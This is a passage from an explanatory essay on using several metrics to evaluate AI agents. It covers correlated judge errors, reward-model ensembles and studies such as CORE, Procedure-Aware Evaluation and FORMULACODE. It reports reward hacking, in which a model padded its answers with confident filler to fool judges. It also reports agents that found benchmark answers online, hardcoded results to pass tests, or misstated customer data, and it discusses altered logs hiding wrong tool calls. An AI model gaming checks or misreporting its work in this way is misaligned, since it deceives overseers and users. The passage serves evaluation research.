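In the meantime, a developer can at least look for gaps before training begins. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, applies the theory in a simple coverage check. The user lists the qualities that matter and states how much of each one every test covers. Two tests that each cover half of a quality give a combined coverage of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This figure is too optimistic if the tests tend to miss the same things, and if they miss exactly the same things, coverage stays at 0.5. The program then flags qualities whose coverage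 is low compared with the best-covered one. For agents, it also multiplies the estimated distortion by a rule-of-thumb factor that grows with the number of tools, about 6.6 for ten tools, and caps the result at 1.

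## Several measures of the same quality, and the errors they share

A shop can add metrics in two ways. It can measure more of the qualities it cares about, such as consent in addition to correctness, which increases coverage. Or it can measure one quality several times, for example by asking three judge models whether the refund was correct, which adds redundancy. Redundancy reduces the effect of mistakes that differ from one measure to the next, but it doesn't provide information about qualities that none of them measure.

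We can compare the two by slightly extending the earlier normal model. Suppose an agent's true quality is the sum of two independent and equally important parts, correctness and consent, each with a variance of 0.5. Each metric measures one part, with an independent error that also has a variance of 0.5. The shop averages its metrics and picks a candidate whose average is 2 standard deviations above the mean.

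| Metrics in the average | Expected quality of the candidate |
|---|---|
| One for correctness | 1.00 |
| Two for correctness | 1.15 |
| An unlimited number for correctness | 1.41 |
| One for correctness and one for consent | 1.41 |

Two metrics that cover both correctness and consent do as well as an unlimited number that cover only correctness. The advantage of covering both shrinks if agents that refund correctly also tend to ask for consent, because a correctness metric then carries some information about both. It grows if the shop trains the agent on its metrics, since unmeasured qualities can then get worse.

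### One trait, different methods

Long before he wrote about social indicators, Donald Campbell studied how psychologists can tell whether a test measures the trait in its name. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A child's score for honesty, for example, depends partly on the child's honesty and partly on whether the score comes from classmates or from a written test.

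Agreement between two very similar methods shows only that the measurement is reliable. Agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Asking one judge model the same question twice therefore tests only its reliability, even if both answers are confident.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted tests of different traits to give different results. To check both requirements, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and calculates all the correlations. They applied this check to a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the methods had a strong influence on the scores and that the measures had almost no validity.

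One common cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every rating they give. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding an implausibly high correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices.

A shop could run the same check on its refund agent. Suppose a judge model rates each conversation for consent and for clarity, and the two ratings correlate at 0.8. The two qualities may in fact occur together. But if the consent ratings barely correlate with what customers say they agreed to, both ratings probably reflect the judge's general impression of the conversation.

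### What averaging removes

We can also use the normal model, M = G + ξ, to calculate how much shared error reduces the benefit of using several metrics. Quality G and each metric's error ξ again have variance 1, but there are now n metrics of the same quality, and the errors of any two metrics have correlation ρ.

To find the variance of the average error, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance consists of n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average error has a variance of

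v = [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average score has a variance of 1 + v, so a candidate 2 standard deviations above the mean has a score of 2√(1 + v). With v as the error variance, the earlier formula for expected quality multiplies this score by 1 / (1 + v). Therefore

E[G] = 2 / √(1 + v)

| Number of metrics | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
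| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

Four metrics raise the candidate's expected quality from 1.41 to 1.79 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.57 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of metrics would raise it only to 1.63, the same as two independent metrics, because v falls towards ρ as n grows but never below it. In general, n metrics whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so four metrics with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6.

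Which metric the shop adds next therefore matters more than how many it uses. If it already averages four judges whose errors correlate at 0.5, adding a fifth of the same kind raises expected quality from 1.57 to 1.58. Adding a metric whose error is independent of the others instead raises it to 1.67, even in a plain average.

### Britain's three measures of money

The British government tried a version of this remedy in 1982 in monetary policy, the field that had prompted Goodhart's remark. It had published targets for money growth since 1976. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) describes the period from the viewpoint of a junior economist at the Bank of England, where Goodhart was the special adviser on monetary policy. In March 1980, the government announced targets several years ahead for one broad measure, £M3, which included cash and most sterling bank deposits.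 It planned to slow £M3 growth from 7–11% a year to 4–8% by 1983–84.

Within months, £M3 was growing faster than the target allowed, normally a sign that policy is too loose. But the economy was in a steep recession and the pound was rising, which suggested that policy was too tight. In *Setting monetary objectives*, a paper for a conference in May 1982, Fforde blames part of the confusion on changes in banking. The government had abolished exchange controls in 1979 and direct controls on credit in 1980, and the main banks had then begun to offer mortgages, all of which changed how much money passed through the banks. Officials relied on other evidence and cut interest rates from 17% to 12% by March 1981, despite the missed target.

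Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Budget that month kept £M3 as the yardstick. A year later the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, repeated that no single measure could fully describe monetary conditions. He set a range of 8–12% for three measures: £M3, another broad measure called PSL2, and M1, a narrow measure of cash and money that people could withdraw on demand (Hansard, 1982).

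The three measures soon diverged. Hansard's *monetary aggregates* gives provisional figures for March and April 1982. Over those two months, £M3 rose by 1.25% (an annual rate of about 8%), PSL2 rose by 2% (about 13%) and M1 fell by 0.5% (about −3%). Two months is too short a period to judge a yearly target, but the shared target range gave officials no way to decide which measure to rely on.

M1 also had its own problems. Bank research published in 1978 found that M1's relationships with the economy were reasonably stable. Several changes then broke those relationships, including banks starting to pay interest on current accounts. One of Hotson's colleagues updated the equations in 1982 and found them "useless for policy".

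This episode is a weak test of using several metrics. Howe set a higher range for £M3 than the government had planned a year earlier, and policy also took account of the exchange rate and other evidence. Fforde thought that refusing to stimulate demand mattered much more than meeting the targets. *The 1981 Budget* instead attributes the trouble to ministers choosing the wrong measure, because the link between £M3 and inflation had not survived the 1970s. If so, a better single measure might have been enough, although M1 is a doubtful candidate because it later broke down. The episode does show that two measures of the same thing can both lose their meaning when the system behind them changes.

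### Multiplying the chances of a miss

Averaging suits scores, but when several checks look for cheating, one alarm can be enough. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers an agent that reports its own successes and a set of K checks that look for false reports. Check k catches a false claim with probability s_k, and the checks work independently. The chance that a false claim escapes all of them is

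(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

Su uses this product as an upper bound on the rate of gaming. If three checks each catch 80% of false claims, 0.2³ = 0.8% get past all three, and with five checks the figure is 0.03%. Several mediocre checks can therefore replace one excellent check, provided they are independent.

A common blind spot removes most of this benefit. Suppose each of the three checks still catches 80% of false claims, but 10% of false claims are invisible to all of them. Each check must then catch 0.8/0.9 = 89% of the visible ones, so the share that escapes is

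0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%

That is over twelve times the share under independence, and further checks with the same blind spot can't reduce it below 10%.

Training can also push that 10% up, because it rewards whatever escapes and so makes invisible claims more common.

Even when the checks are independent, the product of their miss rates is a safer guide to how many false claims escape than to how far a reader can trust the claims that remain. Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false, and counts a false claim as a failure once a check has caught it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 false claims and 10 true ones, and each of three checks catches 80% of false claims. About 8 false claims (0.8%) escape, so 8 of the 18 remaining claims (44%) are false.

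Su's experiments don't settle how well the bound works in practice. In a simulation, replacing a review based on several metrics with one based only on success changed the gaming rate from 11.5% to 11.7%. In a test with two real language models and 60 short tasks, the models made almost no false claims, so extra checks had almost nothing to catch.

Su acknowledges that independence fails if the agent can influence which check it faces, and recommends assigning audits at random. But the proposed method for spending an audit budget still assumes independence. It favours the checks that catch the most for their cost, so the budget could go to several cheap copies of one check instead of a more expensive check that uses different evidence.

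### Five reward models with the same tastes

Researchers began testing this remedy on language models in 2023, using ensembles, or groups of reward models, to score answers. All the models in an ensemble measure the same quality, so the ensemble adds redundancy but doesn't cover any other qualities.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained five much smaller ones to predict its preferences. The five used the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the best. They tested whether the large model's score for the chosen answer would eventually fall as the ensemble had more answers to choose from.

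With clean training data, quality did not fall under any of the three ways of combining the five scores. When Coste and colleagues made 25% of the training labels wrong, quality declined with a plain average of the scores. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the scores, still prevented the decline. In reinforcement learning, these two more cautious methods reduced the decline but also needed a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

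Using the lowest score works if at least one reward model does not overrate the answer, but it cannot help when all five do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several such cases using real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles built from different language models with ensembles built from a single one.

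The more varied ensembles did better. In one test, reward models chose the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the winners with the original model's summaries. The winners scored higher 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by ensembles whose members started from the same model, and 90% when chosen by ensembles whose members started from different models. Under reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score more strongly, the quality of the answers sometimes fell as the ensemble's score rose, though least often with the varied ensembles.

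Some tricks worked on every member of even the varied ensembles:

- A model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, and people had not favoured them.
- A model that they trained to summarise well doubled the length of its summaries and copied much more from the original posts.
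- A model that they trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, and that the reward models then all make the same errors when scoring these unfamiliar answers. On average, the reward models disagreed more as training went on, so growing disagreement did not mean that the ensemble was free of shared errors.

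A test of an ensemble can have the same weakness as the ensemble. The larger reward model used to check the ensembles was trained on the same preference data as they were. Evaluation with a separate judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### Four evaluators and a late collapse

The same pattern appeared in a recent experiment with language models as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A judge read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes". In the first version, the model judged its own work.

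At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers trained the model with the true answers. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward became smoother, as expected from averaging, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found wording that most of the judges accepted. Rentschler and Roberts think it exploited a tendency to agree with confident statements, which the judges apparently shared even though they came from different developers.

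Giving the judge the true answers to 10% of the problems was a much smaller change, but it helped more, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. True answers don't depend on the judges' opinions, so confident wording cannot change them.

The experiment has limits. All the models were small, one of the four judges was the model in training, and the researchers averaged the verdicts without trying the more cautious methods that Coste and colleagues found useful. Checking answers to mathematics problems is also easier than checking whether a customer understood a refund. But the result shows that judges from different developers are not necessarily independent.

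### When agreement hides the error

It would help to measure shared error before it causes damage, and disagreement among the judges seems an obvious place to look. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can mislead. They split each judge's error into a shared part c and a part u that is specific to that judge. With J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

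expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The first formula is the earlier one in another form, with Var(c) equal to ρ and Var(u) equal to 1 − ρ. The second doesn't contain the shared part at all. The table applies both formulas to three panels of four judges, each judge having a total error variance of 1.

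| Correlation between judges' errors | Variance of the average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Of the three panels, the one whose judges agree most has the largest error, so a developer who chose a panel for its agreement would have chosen the worst one. Disagreement can still identify answers that mislead only some of the judges.

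Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the error the judges share. If every judge gives confident answers 0.3 points too much, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were 0.3 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires either evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about the errors.

That evidence has errors too. If the developer compares the panel with a stronger judge, any mistake by that judge makes the whole panel look wrong at once, as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside standards whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. The developer calculates each judge's apparent error against each standard and keeps only the variation common to both results. Good pairs may be hard to find, however. Scores from two outside judge models had a rank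 correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Their experiments suggest that shared error is large in practice. A panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones, close to the 1.6 that the normal model gives for a correlation of 0.5. This estimate relies on a single outside judge, so some of the apparent shared error may be that judge's own error.

In another experiment, a very small model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and five judges chose among them. About 37% of the test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, compared with about 7% for single judges. None of the other ways of combining the scores, including using the lowest, chose clearly better answers than the average. The ensemble reduced the overstatement in the winning scores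 more clearly than it improved the choice of answers.

### One judge or one log behind many metrics

Metrics of different qualities can also share errors if they rely on the same judge. A developer might give a judge model a rubric, which is a list of criteria to score one by one. A rubric with twenty criteria can cover far more of the goal than a single question. But if a confident tone improves the judge's opinion of the whole conversation, all twenty scores rise together. If the judge's errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the twenty scores reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent scores would.

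Training against a rubric therefore carries the same risk as training against one question, because the agent can raise many scores by learning what the judge favors. The reward in Rentschler and Roberts's method can combine several questions and several judges. Adding questions increases coverage, and adding judges increases redundancy, but neither necessarily removes a weakness that all the judges share. To look for such a weakness with Campbell and Fiske's check, the developer could have people score a sample of conversations on the same criteria, then see whether the judge's score for clarity agrees better with the human score for clarity than with the judge's own score for consent.

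Metrics that programs compute from the same log also fail together if the log is wrong. If the farm rover opens the wrong valve and the log omits that call, the rover gets perfect scores on all five CORE metrics. Under Su's bound, three programs that read this log might appear to have a combined miss rate of 0.8%, but they would miss every wrong call that the log omits. A judge model that reads the same log would miss those calls too.

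An extra check is useful only if it gets its information from a different source. For the rover, that could be a moisture sensor beside each plant, and for a refund, the payment company's record. To check consent, the shop might ask a sample of customers. It could also keep the log out of the agent's reach, in the software that passes the agent's calls to its tools. An agent would then have to make two separate systems show the same false result, which is harder than altering one file but still possible if the same password opens both.

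## What joint reporting has shown about agents

Extra metrics take time and money to collect, so a fair test of their value is whether they change a conclusion drawn from a single score. They did in CORE's experiments, where two models had similar final-state results but one made twice as many harmful calls as the other. Several larger studies from 2025 and 2026 allow the same test on more capable agents.

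### Six more conditions for success

*Beyond Task Completion*, by Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus, provides the most direct test. It rescored attempts at τ-bench's retail and airline tasks using Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method with four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own success score. Efficiency covers the time, text and tool calls the agent used, including needless calls. Interaction quality covers the customer's experience, such as how often they had to reply. Procedural integrity covers whether the agent kept to the rules and told the truth.

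From the last two axes they took six yes-or-no checks:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the rules.
- Policy faithfulness: the agent described the rules correctly.
- Execution consistency: the agent did what it said it did.
- Data faithfulness: the facts and figures in its messages matched what the tools returned.
- Intent adherence: the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
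- Question fulfilment: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

Cao and colleagues count a success only if the attempt also passes all six checks, and call it corrupt if it fails any of them. In one airline attempt, a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member wanted compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then passed the customer to a human colleague with a note describing a "Gold member". The attempt got full marks on τ-bench because the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged, as the answer key required, but it failed the data check.

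Cao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-4.1 played the customer. GPT-5 was also the judge, with access to the policy, the reference answer and the whole transcript.

| Tasks and model | Success rate | Rate after six checks | Successes removed | Tasks passed in all four trials | Same, after six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
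| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. Some loss is unavoidable when a success has to pass more tests. An agent that passed each of six independent checks 95% of the time would lose about 26% of its successes, which is close to GPT-5's loss. The differences between models are more informative than the size of each loss. On the retail tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi, 0.68 to 0.61, but Kimi led 0.27 to 0.16 when only successes that passed every check were counted.

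The checks did not change every conclusion. GPT-5 came first on both sets of tasks with or without them, and the order on the airline tasks stayed the same. A shop that could afford any of the three would still have chosen GPT-5, though it might have decided that none was ready to work unsupervised. GPT-5 was able to follow the rules on most retail tasks, but not consistently. It completed 87% of the tasks without a violation in at least one of four trials, but only 24% in all four.

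The separate checks also suggest a different repair for each model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions the policy forbids, Kimi's was misstating the policy, and Mistral's was giving customers wrong data. Mistral finished these tasks fastest and was the best at answering customers' questions, but more than half of its attempts failed the data check. A buyer who looked only at speed and responsiveness would have missed this.

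### How far to trust the checks

These results depend on a judge model, so Cao and colleagues checked its judgements. Human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 chosen at random (89%). They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had disqualified and agreed with 124 of those decisions (95%). For two kinds of improper action, an automated search for calls outside the reference solution supported about 90% of the judge's findings. This check is weaker evidence, because such a call may be part of another valid solution.

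Kimi and Mistral swapped places on the retail tasks, where people did not review every disqualified success. The swap would hold even if a fair number of the disqualifications were wrong. If 10% were wrong, Mistral's rate would rise to 0.21 and Kimi's to 0.30. Their rates would be equal only if more than a fifth of Mistral's disqualifications were wrong and none of Kimi's were.

A larger concern is that GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models judged, and it had the lowest share of corrupt successes. Human reviewers confirmed the violations it flagged at nearly the same rate for all three models, which offers some reassurance. But if GPT-5 favoured itself, it would have done so mainly by overlooking violations, and Cao and colleagues report no comparable review of the attempts it passed.

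The checks also count every violation equally, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Kimi lost one success for telling a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be changed, without mentioning that cabin upgrades are an exception. Mistral lost one for charging a customer $209 for an upgrade after the customer had agreed to pay $69. An airline would consider the second violation far worse.

The $209 case also shows that human reviewers can miss details. Cao and colleagues say that Mistral invented the original price of $131, and they cite the $161 that the customer had paid. But the new fare was $340, and the system charged exactly the difference between $340 and $131. The original fare was therefore probably $131, with the other $30 paying for something else. The disqualification still stands, because the customer had agreed to a charge much smaller than $209.

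Some of the faults were in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 refused to cancel it and found an alternative flight. The simulated customer agreed to the new booking but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and scored 1. If it had made the booking, which the policy permits, the database would have differed from the answer key and the agent would have scored 0.

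Such faults may be common. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They found that removing the faulty tasks improved several metrics at once. If the answer key is wrong, for example, an agent that is right and confident is scored as both unsuccessful and overconfident. Cao and colleagues' figures match all 50 tasks being run four times each, but they describe scoring rules that the original benchmark lacked, so they may have used a later version with some errors fixed.

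Rezaeian and colleagues found that rankings can change even without a judge model, using a check on whether each call can run. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which tool calls change a shared state, a GPT-5.4 agent that followed an unchecked plan had the highest success rate, 69%, but only 48% of its runs were free of invalid calls, compared with 94% for an agent whose plan had passed a check. On the BFCL tasks, the earlier figures for the agent with the unchecked plan (94% success, 47% of runs without invalid calls) imply that at least 47 of every 53 runs with an invalid call still succeeded. How much invalid calls matter therefore depends on the consequences of a failed call.

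### What the same accuracy costs

Cost can change a choice between agents even when nobody has broken a rule. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They also varied the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls its steps. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

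On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Accuracy alone is enough for a buyer who wants the most accurate agent, but a buyer who would give up two or three points to save most of the money also needs to know the cost.

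Kapoor and colleagues summarised these trade-offs with a Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks. Their frontier is stricter than the usual definition because it also compares each agent with mixtures of others. Suppose one agent scores 30% for $10 and another 50% for $100. Splitting the tasks equally between them would score 40% for $55, so an agent that scores 35% for $60 is not on the frontier, although neither of the others beats it alone.

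The choice of cost metric also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of its eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and for three when they counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Dollar prices can change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release. A buyer needs current prices, but someone studying how efficiently an agent works may learn more from token counts.

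Paying for more reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy. Reporting only the best result for each model would have hidden this.

### What the logs contained

Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of the findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent that was supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

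Web benchmarks give an accuracy score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details in a failed attempt. A harm metric reported alongside accuracy could distinguish these failures.

The search overturned one result completely, because the official τ-bench software included a ready-made agent whose instructions contained examples from the actual test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the agent from their analysis. Adding a cost or efficiency metric would not have exposed the leak, because the fault was in the agent's instructions.

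Agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, but this is only a correlation. In OWE-Bench, telling agents to keep changes only if they proved better made them more cautious but didn't improve their results. Rewarding visible checks therefore might not help.

An agent can also reach a correct answer through evidence it should not have used. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might answer yes because of a report dated March 12. The answer could be right for some other reason, but the later report doesn't support it.

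Flynt's method needs a record of which documents each person could open and when each document appeared. A program then scores both the answer and the search, and multiplies their weighted average by

(1 − v)²

where v is the share of the agent's tool calls that broke an access or time limit. Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about an invented company. On the 30 questions about what someone could have known, v was 12.4%, which reduced the average score from 0.468 to 0.359.

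Flynt doesn't report how often correct answers depended on forbidden evidence. Such cases may have been few, since the model's average answer score on these questions was only 0.214. All three detailed examples involve wrong answers, which a comparison with the answer key would have caught. In one example, two judge models gave 0.85 and 0.90 to a false claim that a document did not exist. The judges had neither the answer key nor the agent's log, so the example shows the risk of judging an answer by how plausible it sounds.

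Two other results should be read with caution. In the example about access rights, the agent broke the limits seven times, but its printed final score of 0.230 is what the formula gives before any penalty. On two of the three question types, the model scored higher when it had no access to the company's documents. The wording of the questions may have revealed some answers, as Flynt suggests for one of the two types.

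Some agents write software that later tasks will use, and a task score may not cover that software. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) studied agents that write their own tools. Five ways of organising the agents completed between 29% and 36% of the tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant. But when the researchers tested 222 of the tools on new inputs, 215 scored zero. Handwritten versions passed all the same tests, so the tests were possible to pass. The study used one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the low success rates were already a reason to doubt the agents' work. The tool tests still showed that even the tools from successful sessions were probably unsafe to reuse.

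### Faster code that fails its tests

Agents that make software faster can be scored on speed, on the condition that the software still works correctly. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 957 such tasks from scientific Python software and ran agents on 108 of them. The agents were instructed never to trade correctness for speed. A program then ran the project's own tests and compared the software's results with saved ones. If the agent's version failed either check, the program restored the original code and recorded a speedup of 1, meaning no change.

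| Scaffold and model | Speedup | Advantage over expert | Rejected, of 108 | Tool calls used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2, Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 1.099 | −0.041 | 55 | 2.2% |
| Terminus 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.096 | −0.043 | 55 | 0.6% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 1.083 | −0.021 | 47 | 3.9% |
| Terminus 2, Qwen 3 Coder | 1.068 | −0.045 | 56 | 1.5% |
| Terminus 2, GPT-5 | 1.059 | −0.050 | 54 | 2.9% |
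| OpenHands, Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 1.054 | −0.011 | 50 | 3.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen 3 Coder | 1.035 | −0.030 | 50 | 4.0% |

The correctness checks rejected 367 of the 756 attempts (48.5%). The comparison with saved results might penalise a valid new method, but few rejections depended on it, because all but 28 of the rejected attempts also failed the project's own tests. Without the correctness checks, broken programs could have counted as improvements.

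However, the check may not have changed the ranking. The rejection rates differ little between agents, and Sehgal and colleagues don't report the speedups from before they restored the original code. The ranking does change when they subtract a human expert's speedup on the same problem from the agent's, a difference they call the agent's advantage. OpenHands with Claude has the second-lowest speedup but the best advantage, because other agents made their largest gains on problems where experts also gained a lot. The exact advantages may be unreliable, because Sehgal and colleagues say they averaged them with a geometric mean, which doesn't work for negative numbers. However, a version based on logarithms put the three OpenHands agents in the same order.

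On average, agents used 14.9% of their tool calls to measure speed and only 2.7% to run tests. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that doing so little testing contributed to the failures. The OpenHands agents tested more and had fewer rejections, but the two scaffolds differ in other ways. *PerfAgent* (2026) offers more direct evidence. After each round of work, its software runs the tests that a change could affect and returns any failures to the agent. The final programs were correct more often than when the agent decided for itself what to test. Here the second metric, correctness, improved the work because the agent received the results in time to act on them.

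Correctness checks need evaluation too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording how many wrong repairs a check catches, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases remain unresolved and what the checking costs. The first figure means little without the second, as with recall and precision. Cao and colleagues' review provides part of the second figure by showing how often the judge wrongly disqualified a success, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

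An additional metric can also be misleading. The human experts had the highest overall speedup, 1.104, but their changes made some operations considerably slower. A team that ranked programmers by their worst slowdown might have rejected the experts, even though they made the best trade-offs.

### Two years of progress in reliability

Success rates rose quickly between 2024 and 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had also become much more dependable, using 15 models from that period and twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated attempts go the same way. Robustness is whether the agent still performs well when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

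Consistency shows what these metrics add to a success rate. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average the results over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. If one always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 90% chance on every task, its consistency over many attempts is 0.8², or 0.64. A shop could send the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it would not know which of the second agent's tasks to send.

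One study had agents attempt each task five times, using the 26 airline tasks without known errors and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents' confidence became more accurate and they broke rules less often, but their consistency changed little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool failures, but many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded.

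The contrast between rapid gains in accuracy and slow gains in reliability depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues calculated the overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Two of the three robustness metrics, which together make up two-ninths of the score, were already near their maximum for most models and could hardly rise. The results for individual metrics, such as the persistently low consistency, are stronger evidence than the overall trend.

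Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate requirement, because good results elsewhere could otherwise hide a rare disaster. They used a language model to judge safety and tested only one scaffold for each benchmark.

Readers need the success rate alongside these metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues designed to be independent of ability. An agent that refused every task and reported zero confidence would have perfect outcome consistency, perfect predictability and no rule violations.

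### Revealing a failure and preventing gaming

The studies provide good evidence that a single score can leave out differences that matter to a buyer. The effect on decisions varied. Extra metrics reversed the order of two models in the shop and changed which agents offered good value, but GPT-5 stayed first in Cao and colleagues' tests.

The exact rates are already dated. Cao, Kapoor, Sehgal and their colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and even the newest models in the reliability study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have successors. Rabanser and colleagues found fewer violations among recent models, so today's leading agents may well have a smaller share of corrupt successes than the 27–78% that Cao and colleagues measured. But a scoring program that compares only databases will still accept an unauthorised refund from a newer model.

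None of these studies tested whether joint reporting reduces gaming. In most of them, researchers chose the metrics and then scored existing agents, so the agents had not been trained to do well on the new metrics. An agent trained against Cao and colleagues' six checks could learn to follow the rules, or it could learn which wording satisfies the judge, and it would score well either way. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that developers could game the metrics in their study without fixing the underlying failures.

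To test whether using several metrics prevents gaming, researchers would have to put agents under pressure to score well. They could train one group of agents on success alone and another on several metrics, then compare both groups on a measure neither had trained for, such as customers' own accounts of what they had agreed to. The test would need several rounds, because a trick that works against all the metrics may take time to appear. Public leaderboards could provide weaker evidence. If agents' consistency or compliance rose on the published tasks after developers began competing on that measure, but not on new tasks of the same kind, gaming would be a likely explanation.

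## Turning several metrics into a ranking or a decision

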